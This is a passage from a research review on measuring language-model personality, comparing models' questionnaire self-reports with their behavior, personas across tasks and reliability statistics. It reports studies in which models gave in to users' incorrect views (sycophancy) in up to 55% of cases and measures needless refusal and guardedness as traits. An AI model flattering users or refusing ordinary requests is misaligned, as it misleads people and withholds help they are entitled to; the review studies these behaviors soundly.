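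The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favors the specific questions. Those questions describe a strategy that the model can then adopt, and the scoring rewards it for doing so. A Big Five item such as "worries a lot" does not indicate how many cards to turn over.

### A stable cause or a model following its own words

Suppose a model says on a questionnaire that it intends to think for itself, then refuses to give in to a user during a task. Its training may have made it independent, which would explain both the answer and the refusal. Or the model may be staying consistent with what it said earlier in the conversation, an effect psychologists call priming. Either cause could produce the same correlation between answers and behavior within a conversation, but only a stable cause, such as training, can preserve it when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations.

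For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. The models' average behavior after different questionnaires shows why.

| Questionnaire just before the task | Cards turned over | Answers changed to agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| About being cautious (cards) or independent (dilemmas) | 8.1 | 0% |
| About seeking gains (cards) or deferring when uncertain (dilemmas) | 18.9 | 43% |
| General Big Five | 13.2 | 17% |
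| None | 8.9 | 55% |

Models gave in more than half the time without a questionnaire, but never did right after answering questions about independence. An evaluator who asked about sycophancy and tested it in the same conversation could conclude that a model was hardly sycophantic. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither cards nor dilemmas, changed what the models did. Models following their stated intentions cannot fully explain these effects, because even questions about deferring made them give in less often than no questions did.

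The correlation for honesty fell the least, from .67 to .53, but a few models account for most of it. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven of the others were at .15 or below. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had looked the most human in the first experiment, fell from .72 to −.14.

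The negative correlation for word sorting also remained, and Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. For example, a model might rate its intention to sort without bias at 7 and its intention to sort by quick intuition at 3, then follow the stereotype for 90% of the words every time. Its behavior fits the first strategy 10% of the time and the second 90%. The higher rating goes with the worse fit, so the correlation is −1 even though the behavior never changed.

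The actual results look much like this. Word-sorting scores correlated .98 between the two kinds of conversation, so the models' behavior hardly depended on what they had said. When the researchers analyzed how each model's intentions and behavior changed from one strategy to the other, the correlation became slightly positive (.16). The models endorsed unbiased sorting but stereotyped anyway. This mismatch is not evidence that stronger intentions made them more biased.

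Differences between the two strategies also produced much of the correlation for sycophancy, which dropped to −.02 in the same analysis. The researchers consider that analysis unsuitable for honesty because the two honesty strategies are not opposites. In the card game, the correlation rose from .22 to .46. The card game result, though the weakest of the three positive results, is therefore the best evidence that a model's intentions and behavior change together, at least when both are in the same conversation.

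### Replies to real users

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared language models' questionnaire answers with their replies to 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each query came with five possible replies, and 681 people had earlier rated how closely these matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if people who scored higher on agreeableness identified more with it (a correlation of at least .30).

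The models did not write replies of their own. Instead, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each of the prepared replies. A trait's score was

average over queries of (average of log *P*(reply | query) over the replies that express the trait)

where *P*(reply | query) is the probability of the whole reply. This calculation requires access to a model's probabilities, so Song and colleagues used eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. For each model, they ranked the five traits from strongest to weakest by each method and correlated the rankings.

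| Methods compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 44-item and 10-item Big Five questionnaires | .77 |
| 44-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | .26 |
| 10-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | .11 |

Each model's correlation is based on ranking only five traits, so it means little on its own, and individual results ranged from −.80 to .90. The difference between the averages is more reliable. Each additional word lowers a reply's raw probability, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length. Questionnaire scores also predicted which replies people identified with, even among people whose data had not been used to label the replies.

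Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognized what the questionnaire items measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect, models scored about .8 at identifying the traits behind Big Five items, but only .09 for the queries and replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of the variation in answers that depended on the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and agreement with the reply probabilities improved. Some of the consistency in a model's self-description therefore comes from recognizing that several items measure the same trait.

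More specific questions do not always help either. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice. The 25 models answered in their own words, and a model judge decided which of two opposite actions each answer recommended. Self-reports predicted the advice poorly, even though the scenarios came from the same statements. For instance, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. The questions that predicted behavior in the card game were narrower, since they asked about a specific strategy over the next 20 rounds. Contreras also found a gap between self-reports and behavior with a questionnaire about traits suited to language models, such as a habit of refusing needlessly.

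### Whether fuller personas would change behavior

Wigler and colleagues argue that the single-sentence personas in *The Personality Illusion* had too little detail. They cite research in which backstories of 2,500 words kept a model much more firmly in character. On this view, the models could have behaved agreeably if the prompt had given them a fuller description.

The sequel tested personas again but only partly answers the objection. Its 30 personas were one-line descriptions from a public collection, such as "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians". They made self-reports more stable. The correlation between openness scores in two conversations rose from .01 to .61, and answers to the specific questions also became more repeatable. But across separate conversations, the personas gave no model a link between self-report and behavior that it had lacked before. The average link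 for honesty fell from .53 to .38, and the one for sycophancy rose only from −.07 to .09.

These results rule out the possibility that the gap arose because the models' self-reports were too unstable to predict anything. They don't show how a fuller persona would affect behavior, since knowing that someone dislikes gossip doesn't help predict how they would play cards. Song and colleagues found a similar gap with personas defined by gender, age, politics or education. The personas shifted answers to a values questionnaire in roughly the direction that surveys find among real people, but the changes in reply probabilities were unrelated to the differences found in surveys.

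The life stories written from 1,000-word prompts showed that longer personas can shape text, but telling a story in character is different from making a choice. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tests behavior more directly. It gave agents ten personas of about 80 words each, such as a quick and intuitive one or a methodical one, and compared each persona's behavior across tasks with different stories around them. According to *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a review of work on personas, the story around a task explains several times more of the variation in behavior than the persona does. The personas that do carry over from one story to another are described in words that correspond to available actions.

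The behavior described in a persona may therefore matter more than the persona's length. But naming an action in the persona comes close to ordering it. If an agent is told to read every document before deciding and does so, it has followed an instruction, and researchers learn little about whether a personality can guide its behavior. *The Story Shapes the Agent* avoided such explicit directions for this reason.

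## Twenty-five models rated by themselves, by people and by other models

Most researchers who have compared models' self-reports with their behavior used the Big Five, so the mismatch could come from the choice of traits rather than from the models. Contreras tested this explanation by writing a new questionnaire about things language models do. Twenty-five models answered it, and people and model judges then rated the same models' replies to ordinary requests. The models had no assigned personas, so the scores describe their default characters.

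### Whether human trait words fit models

The Big Five traits come from words used to describe people, and two chatbots may differ mainly in habits that those words leave out, such as how readily they refuse a request. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into three questions: whether Big Five questionnaires describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the answers reflect internal factors like those in human personality.

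The 25 models also answered the 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Its extraversion items had a reliability of only .17, although those worded in the extraverted direction reached .93 by themselves. Contreras attributes the difference to the models' tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. If a model agrees both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved, its extraversion score means very little.

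If human vocabulary causes the gap between self-report and behavior, questions about refusals and disclaimers should narrow it. If they don't, the gap must have another cause, perhaps the way models describe themselves.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Contreras started from 12 kinds of behavior that AI researchers had already documented, including flattering agreement, needless refusal and unrequested detail. Each kind had 20 statements, about half of them worded so that agreement indicates less of the behavior. The statements describe actions, not feelings, as in "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Another 60 items each describe a scenario and offer a choice of responses.

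The models came from 17 developers, were all available in early 2026, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each answered all 300 items 30 times, giving 225,000 answers, and no model refused more than one item in a thousand. The older models that Lee and colleagues tested refused far more often.

A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five groups, which Contreras named after reading the items in each. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and showing engagement. Deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. Boldness combines originality with confidence, guardedness is caution about requests, and verbosity includes preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. Contreras settled on five groups partly by judgment, setting aside a statistical rule chosen in advance because it favored many small groups that were hard to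 interpret.

The final questionnaire keeps 100 statements and is very reliable by the usual standards. Answers to the statements within each group were highly consistent (at least .93), and the models' average scores hardly changed between sets of runs. For seven models, Contreras could also compute scores from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, and these correlated .999 with the scores from repeated runs.

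That reliability applies to differences between models. Within a single model, the small changes from run to run mostly followed no pattern, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found when they checked the design of *The Personality Illusion*. Contreras avoided this problem by averaging each model's 30 runs and comparing the averages.

### Three ways of scoring the replies

To sample the models' behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts, four for each trait, and had each model answer every prompt five times, which produced 2,500 replies. People and model judges rated the replies on the same five statements, which the table paraphrases.

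| Trait | What the raters judged | One of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Whether the reply fitted the user's situation or was generic | A pharmacy worker asks how common rat poisons differ |
| Deference | Whether it left the judgment to the user | Someone plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes |
| Boldness | Whether it took an original approach | An accounting department needs a name for its kickball team |
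| Guardedness | Whether it held back from engaging fully | A novelist wants a realistic scene about getting a fake driver's license |
| Verbosity | Whether it gave more information than the user wanted | Someone asks when the Roman Empire fell |

Three model judges rated the full collection. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, giving 906 ratings in all. Software also counted words, formatting marks, exclamation marks, disclaimers, offers of further help and refusal phrases.

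People agreed only modestly when rating single replies. Their intraclass correlations were .43 for guardedness, .42 for verbosity, .25 for boldness, .20 for deference and .18 for responsiveness. The model judges agreed more, with correlations ranging from .82 for guardedness to .31 for deference, but their agreement on responsiveness, deference and boldness was still below the minimum Contreras had set in advance.

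### Readers agree with each other more than with the models

The next table gives correlations across the 25 models. Each model has one average score per trait from each method.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | near 0 | .25 |
| Boldness | .10 | near 0 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | near 0 | .63 |
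| Verbosity | .40 | near 0 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

With only 25 models, the 95% interval for each correlation in the first column extends roughly .35 to .45 on either side, and all five intervals include zero. For a single trait, the true agreement could still be as high as the .29 to .41 that Connelly and Ones found between people and their observers. The average is more precise, with an interval of −.07 to .18, entirely below the human range. Changing the vocabulary therefore did not bring the agreement between models' self-reports and observer ratings up to the human level.

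The average of .51 in the last column shows that the replies differed in ways that both people and judges noticed, so there were differences for an accurate self-report to reflect. Part of the .51 may come from the method, since people and judges rated the same statements and some of the same replies, while the models rating themselves answered differently worded statements and saw no replies.

Wright and colleagues found that model judges can recognize the traits that self-reports measure in text written by people, but a diary probably reveals more about a person than a reply about rat poison does about a model.

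### Claude Opus 4.6 on guardedness

Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as one of the least guarded models, 1.98 standard deviations below the average of the 25. People rated it slightly more guarded than average, at +0.27, but that score is based on only 26 ratings of eight replies and has a standard error of 0.57.

Random error in people's ratings pulls scores towards the average, so even a perfectly accurate self-description would not produce a rating of −1.98. People's average ratings of guardedness had an estimated reliability of .62. The expected rating is therefore

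−1.98 × √.62 ≈ −1.56

The actual rating is about three standard errors higher, so rater noise probably does not explain the whole difference. However, eight replies may not be typical of the model.

Gemini 3.1 Flash showed the opposite pattern. It rated itself the most guarded model (+1.49), but people rated it the second least guarded (−1.38). Other models described themselves quite accurately. DeepSeek R1, for example, rated itself at +0.59, and people rated it at +0.15. Across all 25 models, the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings was −.14.

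The 300 replies that people read were unevenly spread across the prompts, which makes some comparisons between models unfair. For example, people rated Claude Haiku 4.5 the least bold model (−2.07), but none of the seven replies they read from it answered a prompt designed to bring out boldness, such as the ones asking for a fairy tale or kickball names.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

As with the users' ratings of Zou and colleagues' chatbots, unreliable measures limit how high a correlation can be. Dividing by that limit is called the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

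corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The models' average self-reports were so stable that their reliability is close to 1 and hardly affects the result. For guardedness, the calculation is

−.14 ÷ √(.62 × 1) ≈ −.14 ÷ .79 ≈ −.18

The correction moves every correlation further from zero, so it cannot make a small negative correlation positive. The other corrected values are .26 for responsiveness, .14 for boldness and −.18 for deference. Contreras concludes that noisy ratings do not explain the weak agreement on these four traits. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people rated it more reliably than any other trait and agreed most closely with the judges about it.

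The corrected correlations are best guesses at what perfect ratings would give, but they are no more certain than the original ones. Dividing by .79 also widens the interval around the guardedness correlation, and the reliability of .62 is itself an estimate from 25 models.

### Verbosity, the possible exception

For verbosity, the people's ratings were so unreliable that even a perfect self-report could have correlated only about .56 with them. The observed correlation was .40, so the corrected value is

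.40 ÷ .56 ≈ .71

This would be impressive agreement, and there is good reason to expect it, because anyone can see a preamble or a closing offer of help. Contreras also computed the correlation separately for each prompt. The average was a statistically significant .22, and 13 of the 20 correlations were positive.

But one model accounts for much of the result. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as 3.72 standard deviations less verbose than average, and people also rated it the least verbose (−1.77). The published scores for each model give a correlation of about .35, slightly below the reported .40. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the correlation falls to about .11. The analysis by prompt does not remove this problem, because all 20 correlations use the same 25 self-reports, including the extreme one.

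OpenAI's models also shaped the verbosity scale. When Contreras repeated the factor analysis without the four OpenAI models, the match between the old and new verbosity factors fell to .61, where 1 means identical. Removing another developer's models hardly changed the factor in most cases. Contreras treats verbosity as a promising candidate that needs more models, and this seems right. Self-report succeeded for one very terse model, which described itself as terse, but that is little evidence about the other 24.

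### Whether the traits stay separate

The scores for the 25 models fail Campbell and Fiske's test, which requires agreement between raters about the same trait to be stronger than the correlations between different traits. In the self-reports, deference correlates at about −.64 with guardedness, and responsiveness at about −.63 with boldness. Both correlations are much stronger than the average agreement of .09 between self-reports and people's ratings. The three Claude models contribute a lot to the first correlation because they all described themselves as highly deferential and unguarded.

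People's ratings have a similar problem, because the human panel did not measure five independent traits. Their scores for responsiveness and guardedness correlate at about −.75, which is stronger than the agreement between people and judges on any trait. The two statements overlap in meaning, since a reply that holds back can hardly deal fully with the user's situation. Raters may also have scored both from one overall impression of how helpful the reply was.

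The new scales seem to differ from the Big Five. In an early version of the analysis, no correlation between a new trait and a Big Five trait exceeded .50, and none was significant after Contreras adjusted for the number of tests. Contreras later corrected the scoring of the new traits, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### When judges agree with the self-report and people do not

Self-reports clearly agreed with the judges on only one trait, responsiveness (.53). On that trait, self-reports agreed much less with people (.18), even though people and judges agreed with each other (.59). Contreras asked whether a single trait could produce all three numbers.

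Suppose that each measure reflects the same underlying responsiveness plus its own unrelated error. Let *s*, *p* and *j* be the correlations of the self-reports, the people's ratings and the judges' ratings with that underlying trait. The three observed correlations should then be

self-report and people = *s* × *p*

self-report and judges = *s* × *j*

people and judges = *p* × *j*

Multiplying the last two gives *s* × *p* × *j*². No correlation can exceed 1, so *j*² is at most 1, and the product cannot be larger than *s* × *p*. The correlation between self-reports and people must therefore be at least

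.53 × .59 ≈ .31

The observed value of .18 is too low for a single trait to produce, because *j*² would have to be .31 ÷ .18, or about 1.7, which is impossible. Noise in the people's ratings does not explain the low value, because it lowers *p*, which appears on both sides of the comparison.

If the shortfall is real, the judges' ratings and the self-reports share something that people's ratings lack. Contreras suggests it is a common standard, learned in training, of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model that has learned this standard describes itself accordingly, and a judge that has learned it gives higher ratings to replies that fit it. The judge would then be favoring a style that many developers teach their models, rather than its own answers.

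Length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings, which rose from .53 to .67 when Contreras controlled for them. Any standard the two share must involve something subtler than these features.

Twenty-five models are too few to establish that the shortfall is real. Contreras repeatedly resampled the 25 models with replacement and recalculated the shortfall each time. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was .14 below the minimum on the full data, but the 95% interval ran from .36 below it to .07 above it, so a single common trait is still possible. In a simpler test, self-reports agreed significantly better with judges than with people (*p* = .042), but that result would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits.

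An earlier version of the paper reported stronger evidence, with a correlation of .04 between self-reports and people's ratings and a formal test that rejected a single common trait (*p* = .007). Contreras then found that the scores had averaged the 29 responsiveness statements without reversing the 11 that run in the opposite direction. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated negatively with the correct ones (−.42). The correction did not change the overall conclusion about self-reports, but the responsiveness result is now only a suspicion.

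People's ratings on the four prompts written to bring out responsiveness had a reliability of about zero, so they can't show whether the models' self-reports were accurate. Self-reports correlated −.42 with these ratings, but this is not evidence that the models that claimed to be most responsive were the least so.

The suspicion still matters for anyone who uses model judges to validate a questionnaire. The responsiveness scale would have looked fairly valid if only the model judges' ratings had been used. Adding judges or checking that they agree would not have revealed the problem if all the judges had learned the same standard.

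### Counting words and choosing responses

The software counts provide a check that needs no raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, while self-reported guardedness correlated .46. The .46 may be partly luck, since there were 30 such correlations and only 25 models, but a good verbosity scale should have predicted word count better than a guardedness scale did.

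The judges' verbosity scores correlated .87 with a reply's length in words, and people's correlated .44, so length accounts for about 76% of the variation in the judges' scores and 19% of the variation in people's. The judges mostly scored length, which software can measure at almost no cost. The raters were supposed to judge whether a reply contained more than the user wanted, which depends on the question. A parent who has found unknown pills in a teenager's backpack may want a long answer, while someone asking when Rome fell may not.

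Counting refusal phrases did not work as a measure of guardedness. Models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded to people, with a correlation of −.42. Contreras suspects that the list picked up polite deflections, because the prompts invited varying degrees of caution but seldom an outright refusal. Self-reported guardedness correlated .39 with the count, but this is not evidence for the questionnaire, because the count was not a valid measure.

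The 60 scenario items covered the same kinds of behavior as the direct statements, and the same models answered both. Yet the two sets of scores had an average correlation of −.067, so a model that ranked high by one method could rank anywhere by the other. Contreras used the direct statements for the main analysis. It is unclear from these results which format, if either, captures a model's view of itself.

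### How far the results reach

The 25 models are not fully independent, because models from one developer often share data and training methods. Contreras therefore repeated the analysis without each developer's models in turn, and no correlation of .20 or more changed sign. This supports the general pattern but does not make the estimates much more precise. Confirming a correlation of .40, the value for verbosity, would take about 50 models.

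The behavior also comes from only 20 prompts, all short requests for information, advice or writing. A model that is guarded about medical questions may not be guarded about a fake driver's license. More prompts might reveal steadier differences between models, and self-reports might match those differences better.

Contreras worked alone, from writing the items to analyzing the results, and the scoring error shows the risk of doing so. But Contreras registered the plan in advance, listed the departures from it, released the data and disclosed the error, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

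The new questionnaire rules out the simplest form of the objection, that models' self-reports fail only because the questions use words meant for people, but questionnaires in general may still be a problem. A model may behave like a survey respondent when rating statements from 1 to 5 and like an assistant when helping a pharmacy worker. Kocielnik and colleagues' task-specific questions, for example, mostly stopped predicting behavior in a separate conversation. Contreras did not run a controlled test with paraphrased questions, and the only other format, scenario items, ranked the models differently from the direct statements. The gap could therefore reflect a poor self-description or a character that changes with the kind of conversation.

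## The same persona in four kinds of conversation

Psychologists argued for decades about how much a person's character changes with the situation. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb published daily records of how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was only about .14. Mischel (2004) writes in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

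### The person-situation debate

Walter Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed several studies that compared people's behavior across situations and found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4. So the most talkative people at a party are often not the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the idea of traits. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is poor evidence of a trait, and that averages over many occasions are much more stable.

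*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) concluded that both sides of the debate were right. In this line of research, people carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and rate several times a day how extraverted, agreeable and so on they are being at that moment. A typical person varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, but people's averages in one week correlated about .9 with their averages in another. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites more recent intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for momentary Big Five behavior, which also means that most of the variation lies within people.

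Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts and introverts both have quiet and talkative hours, but people differ in their average state, and each person's average changes little. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) also explains these states as the product of mental processes such as goals and beliefs.

The correlation of .9 is compatible with Mischel's .3 to .4. One week of a person's life contains much the same mix of parties, seminars and quiet evenings as another, so the averages can match even if the person's behavior at parties does not predict their behavior in seminars.

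### Shifting together and changing places

"Behavior depends on the situation" can mean two things. In the invented example below, three personas receive talkativeness scores from 1 to 5 in small talk and in a dispute. The last three columns show alternative sets of scores for the dispute.

| Persona | Small talk | Dispute: all shift together | Dispute: differences shrink | Dispute: order changes |
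|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Cleo | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with small talk | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −.50 |

The average falls by one point in all three versions, which is a mean shift. Rank-order consistency is a separate property and describes whether the personas stay in the same order. If all the personas shift by the same amount, researchers can compare them in any setting, as long as they use the same setting for every persona. If the differences shrink, the order stays the same, but rating error can easily hide a gap of 0.2 points. If the order changes, no single setting can show which persona is the most talkative in general.

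A change of order may still be part of someone's character. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a study at another summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations, including being teased by another child and being praised by an adult. The researchers converted the scores to standard deviations above or below the camp's average in each situation, which removes the mean shift. If the remaining variation were noise, a child's profile on one set of occasions should not resemble that child's profile on another. In the two published examples, the profiles correlated .89 and .49. The first child was far more aggressive than others when warned by an adult, but less aggressive than others when another child approached in a friendly way.

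### Ten personas and four tasks

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave language-model agents the same personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low, making ten personas. Their conversation partner was always an agent with no assigned personality. A language model rated how pleasant and intense the emotions in each conversation were.

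| Task | What the persona does | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-breaking | Answers three casual questions, for example about its free time | Pleasant and lively |
| Negotiation | Demands a refund from a seller who wants a bad review removed | Unpleasant, moderately intense |
| Group decision | Agrees with a partner on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a museum fire | Moderate on both |
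| Empathy | Comforts someone who has failed an exam again | Pleasant and calm |

The researchers do not name the model or give the number of conversations. Every agreement rate they report is a multiple of 10%, which suggests they ran ten conversations per persona in each of the two tasks that ended in a decision.

They measured personality in the text with LIWC, with a classifier that predicts traits from single utterances, and with a model judge. The LIWC word counts barely changed between tasks. Positive emotion words made up 10.3 or 10.4% of what agreeable personas wrote and 4.6 or 4.7% of what disagreeable ones wrote in every task. This is odd, since a quarrel over a refund should contain fewer cheerful words than small talk. Sentence length varied more. Personas high in openness wrote 4.0 more words per sentence than those low in it during ice-breaking, but only 1.2 more during the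 negotiation.

The judge's ratings of high and low personas differed most in ice-breaking and the group decision, and less in the negotiation and the empathy task. The classifier also separated the personas best in ice-breaking but did worse on the group decision, so the two measures give different results on whether that task brings out personality. The judge had been told the type of conversation and may have adjusted its ratings for the situation. The researchers conclude that the cooperative tasks brought out extraversion and agreeableness, while the negotiation brought out neuroticism.

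The next table shows how often the personas reached an agreement with their partner.

| Assigned trait | Negotiation, high | Negotiation, low | Group decision, high | Group decision, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

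The average rate rises from 7% in the negotiation to 65% in the group decision. Personas with higher rates in one task do not seem to have higher rates in the other, since the correlation across the ten personas is −.21. But this is weak evidence, because if each persona had ten negotiations, only seven of the hundred ended in agreement, and ten personas are too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

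Concessions show the effect of agreeableness more clearly. In the negotiation, agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of the refund and disagreeable buyers less than 10%. In the group decision, the researchers added up how many places each artwork had moved from the persona's first ranking. A total of 12 would mean fully adopting the partner's opposite ranking. Agreeable personas scored about 6 or 7, and disagreeable ones stayed below 3. Neurotic personas were less predictable, conceding almost nothing in the negotiation but reaching agreement in 90% of the group decisions.

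### Inconsistency or adaptation

The neurotic personas' behavior could be a failure to stay in character, or it could be how an anxious person acts, resisting when threatened and cooperating when the mood is friendly. Han, Kwon and Gratch favor the second explanation, adaptation, because the changes were coherent and fitted the goals of each task. But any model that follows its task instructions will sound angrier in a refund dispute, even without a persona. Testing an agent without a persona in the same role would show how much of the change comes from the task alone.

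Mischel and Shoda's method could separate the two readings. Researchers would write several refund disputes and several group decisions, subtract the average for each kind of task, and check whether each persona's profile repeats. The pattern is stable if neurotic personas resist in every dispute and yield in every group decision, but is better described as inconsistent if the profile changes when only the product or the wording changes. Repeating each kind of task matters because, as Kocielnik and colleagues found, a model's scores may hardly repeat even when the settings stay the same.

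Even if a model's pattern is stable, showing that it fits the situation requires data from people. Han, Kwon and Gratch plan such a comparison. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) analyzed posts on Reddit, and *Personas Are Not People* (2026) summarizes the findings. About 72 to 74% of the variation in 26 traits was within persons, although this figure includes measurement noise. Models prompted with personas did not track the changes that context produced. A model may therefore change a great deal between tasks without changing as people do.

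### Personality, role and style in an electronics store

Moving from small talk to a refund dispute changes a persona's role, goal and mood at once. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied some of these separately. GPT-5.2 played an agent with one of six personality settings, either high on one of the Big Five traits or no assigned personality. The agent was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics store or a customer there. The researchers told it to be as emotional as possible, told it to be as rational as possible, or gave no instruction about style. They generated 20 dialogues per language for each of the 54 combinations, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese.

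Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the agent from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. Its instructions were to "evaluate observed behavior, not assumed background personality" and to give a neutral 3 when the evidence was weak. The table shows the approximate share of variation in the English scores that came from each source. For each trait, the analysis compares agents assigned a high level of that trait with agents assigned no personality.

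| Judged trait | Assigned personality | Role | Style | Personality combined with role or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 19% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 12% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 5% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 10% |

The role and style columns show mean shifts, which affect agents with and without the trait alike. The last column shows how much the gap between those agents depended on the setting. For extraversion, the setting mostly shifted both groups by a similar amount, while for openness it also changed how much difference the persona made.

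These percentages depend heavily on which conditions the researchers chose. Asking for as much emotion as possible is extreme, and a milder instruction would probably have had a smaller effect. The personality settings were less extreme, since none of them set a trait low. GPT-5.2 is presumably fairly agreeable and conscientious already, so telling it to be kind or organized could add little. A disagreeable persona would probably have raised personality's 12% share for agreeableness.

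The style instructions also had some of the same effects as a persona. In a published dialogue, Alice has no assigned personality but is told to be as emotional as possible, and she says she has felt overwhelmed and lonely for weeks. The Alice told to be rational helps plan Monday's work, with deadlines and two checkpoints. A judge that scores observed behavior should rate the first Alice as more neurotic and the second as more conscientious, although neither prompt mentioned either trait.

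The instruction about observed behavior therefore makes the scores easy to interpret as descriptions of a conversation but risky to interpret as descriptions of an agent. Without an assigned personality, agents seemed more conscientious and less open in the store than in casual chat. Buying a microwave calls for orderly questions and leaves little room for imagination. The rule about weak evidence may add to this effect, because a judge that finds no sign of openness should give a 3, the same score it would give for evidence of moderate openness. Among salespeople, all the personality settings except neuroticism produced similar profiles, much as the differences shrank in the invented example.

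A second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rescored the English dialogues. Its scores correlated with Gemini's from .50 for agreeableness to .90 for neuroticism, but no people rated the dialogues. The English and Japanese results were broadly similar, typically differing by 0.30 to 0.50 points depending on the trait. Except for neuroticism, these differences were at most about as large as those between the two judges on the same English text. The gaps between languages were largest in a few combinations, such as emotional chat without an assigned personality, which seemed less neurotic in Japanese. The judge's instructions were in English for both languages, which may have affected the Japanese scores.

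### How many settings a rating needs

Collecting more dialogues in one setting does not solve the problem. Suppose 30% of the variation in single scores comes from lasting differences between agents, 30% from how each agent responds to a particular setting, and 40% from chance. With 20 dialogues in one setting, chance almost averages out, but the response to that setting remains. The share of variation that reflects the lasting differences is

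.30 ÷ (.30 + .30 + .40/20) ≈ .48

With four dialogues in each of five settings, the total is still 20, but the share becomes

.30 ÷ (.30 + .30/5 + .40/20) ≈ .79

A thousand dialogues in the first setting could not raise the share above .50, however repeatable they made the score.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of settings needed if researchers know the average correlation *r* between scores from different settings. An average over settings reaches a reliability of .80 with

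4 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

settings. At Newcomb's .14 this comes to 25, and at .30, the lower end of Mischel's range, it comes to 10. The settings must also vary in the ways that matter. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of how context changes models' traits, describes a situation by who is involved, where they are and what they are doing. Ten refund disputes over different products would change hardly any of these.

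### From personas to default characters

The agents without an assigned personality are direct evidence that a model's default character can look different in a store and in a chat. The persona results are weaker evidence about default character, which comes from training. A model given both a persona prompt and a role prompt has to reconcile the two instructions, and it may follow either one over the other. Personas with opposite adjectives can also keep their order on a trait through shifts that would reorder default characters. Results from one model cannot show whether different models keep their order across kinds of conversation.

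*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts. Agreement between the five rankings, measured by Kendall's W, averaged .66, where 1 means the order never changes. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about .58 between any two contexts. That correlation is higher than Mischel's figures for people, but the models' scores were averages, which are steadier than single acts. About 20% of the variation in these averages came from contexts affecting some models differently than others.

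By the same formula, researchers would need about three contexts to measure an average trait with a reliability of .80. The number varied widely by trait, from one context for surprise (W = .90) to about 16 for fear (W = .36). Zhao and colleagues similarly compare AI agents' habits across different kinds of tasks.

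## Traits inferred from the records of agents at work

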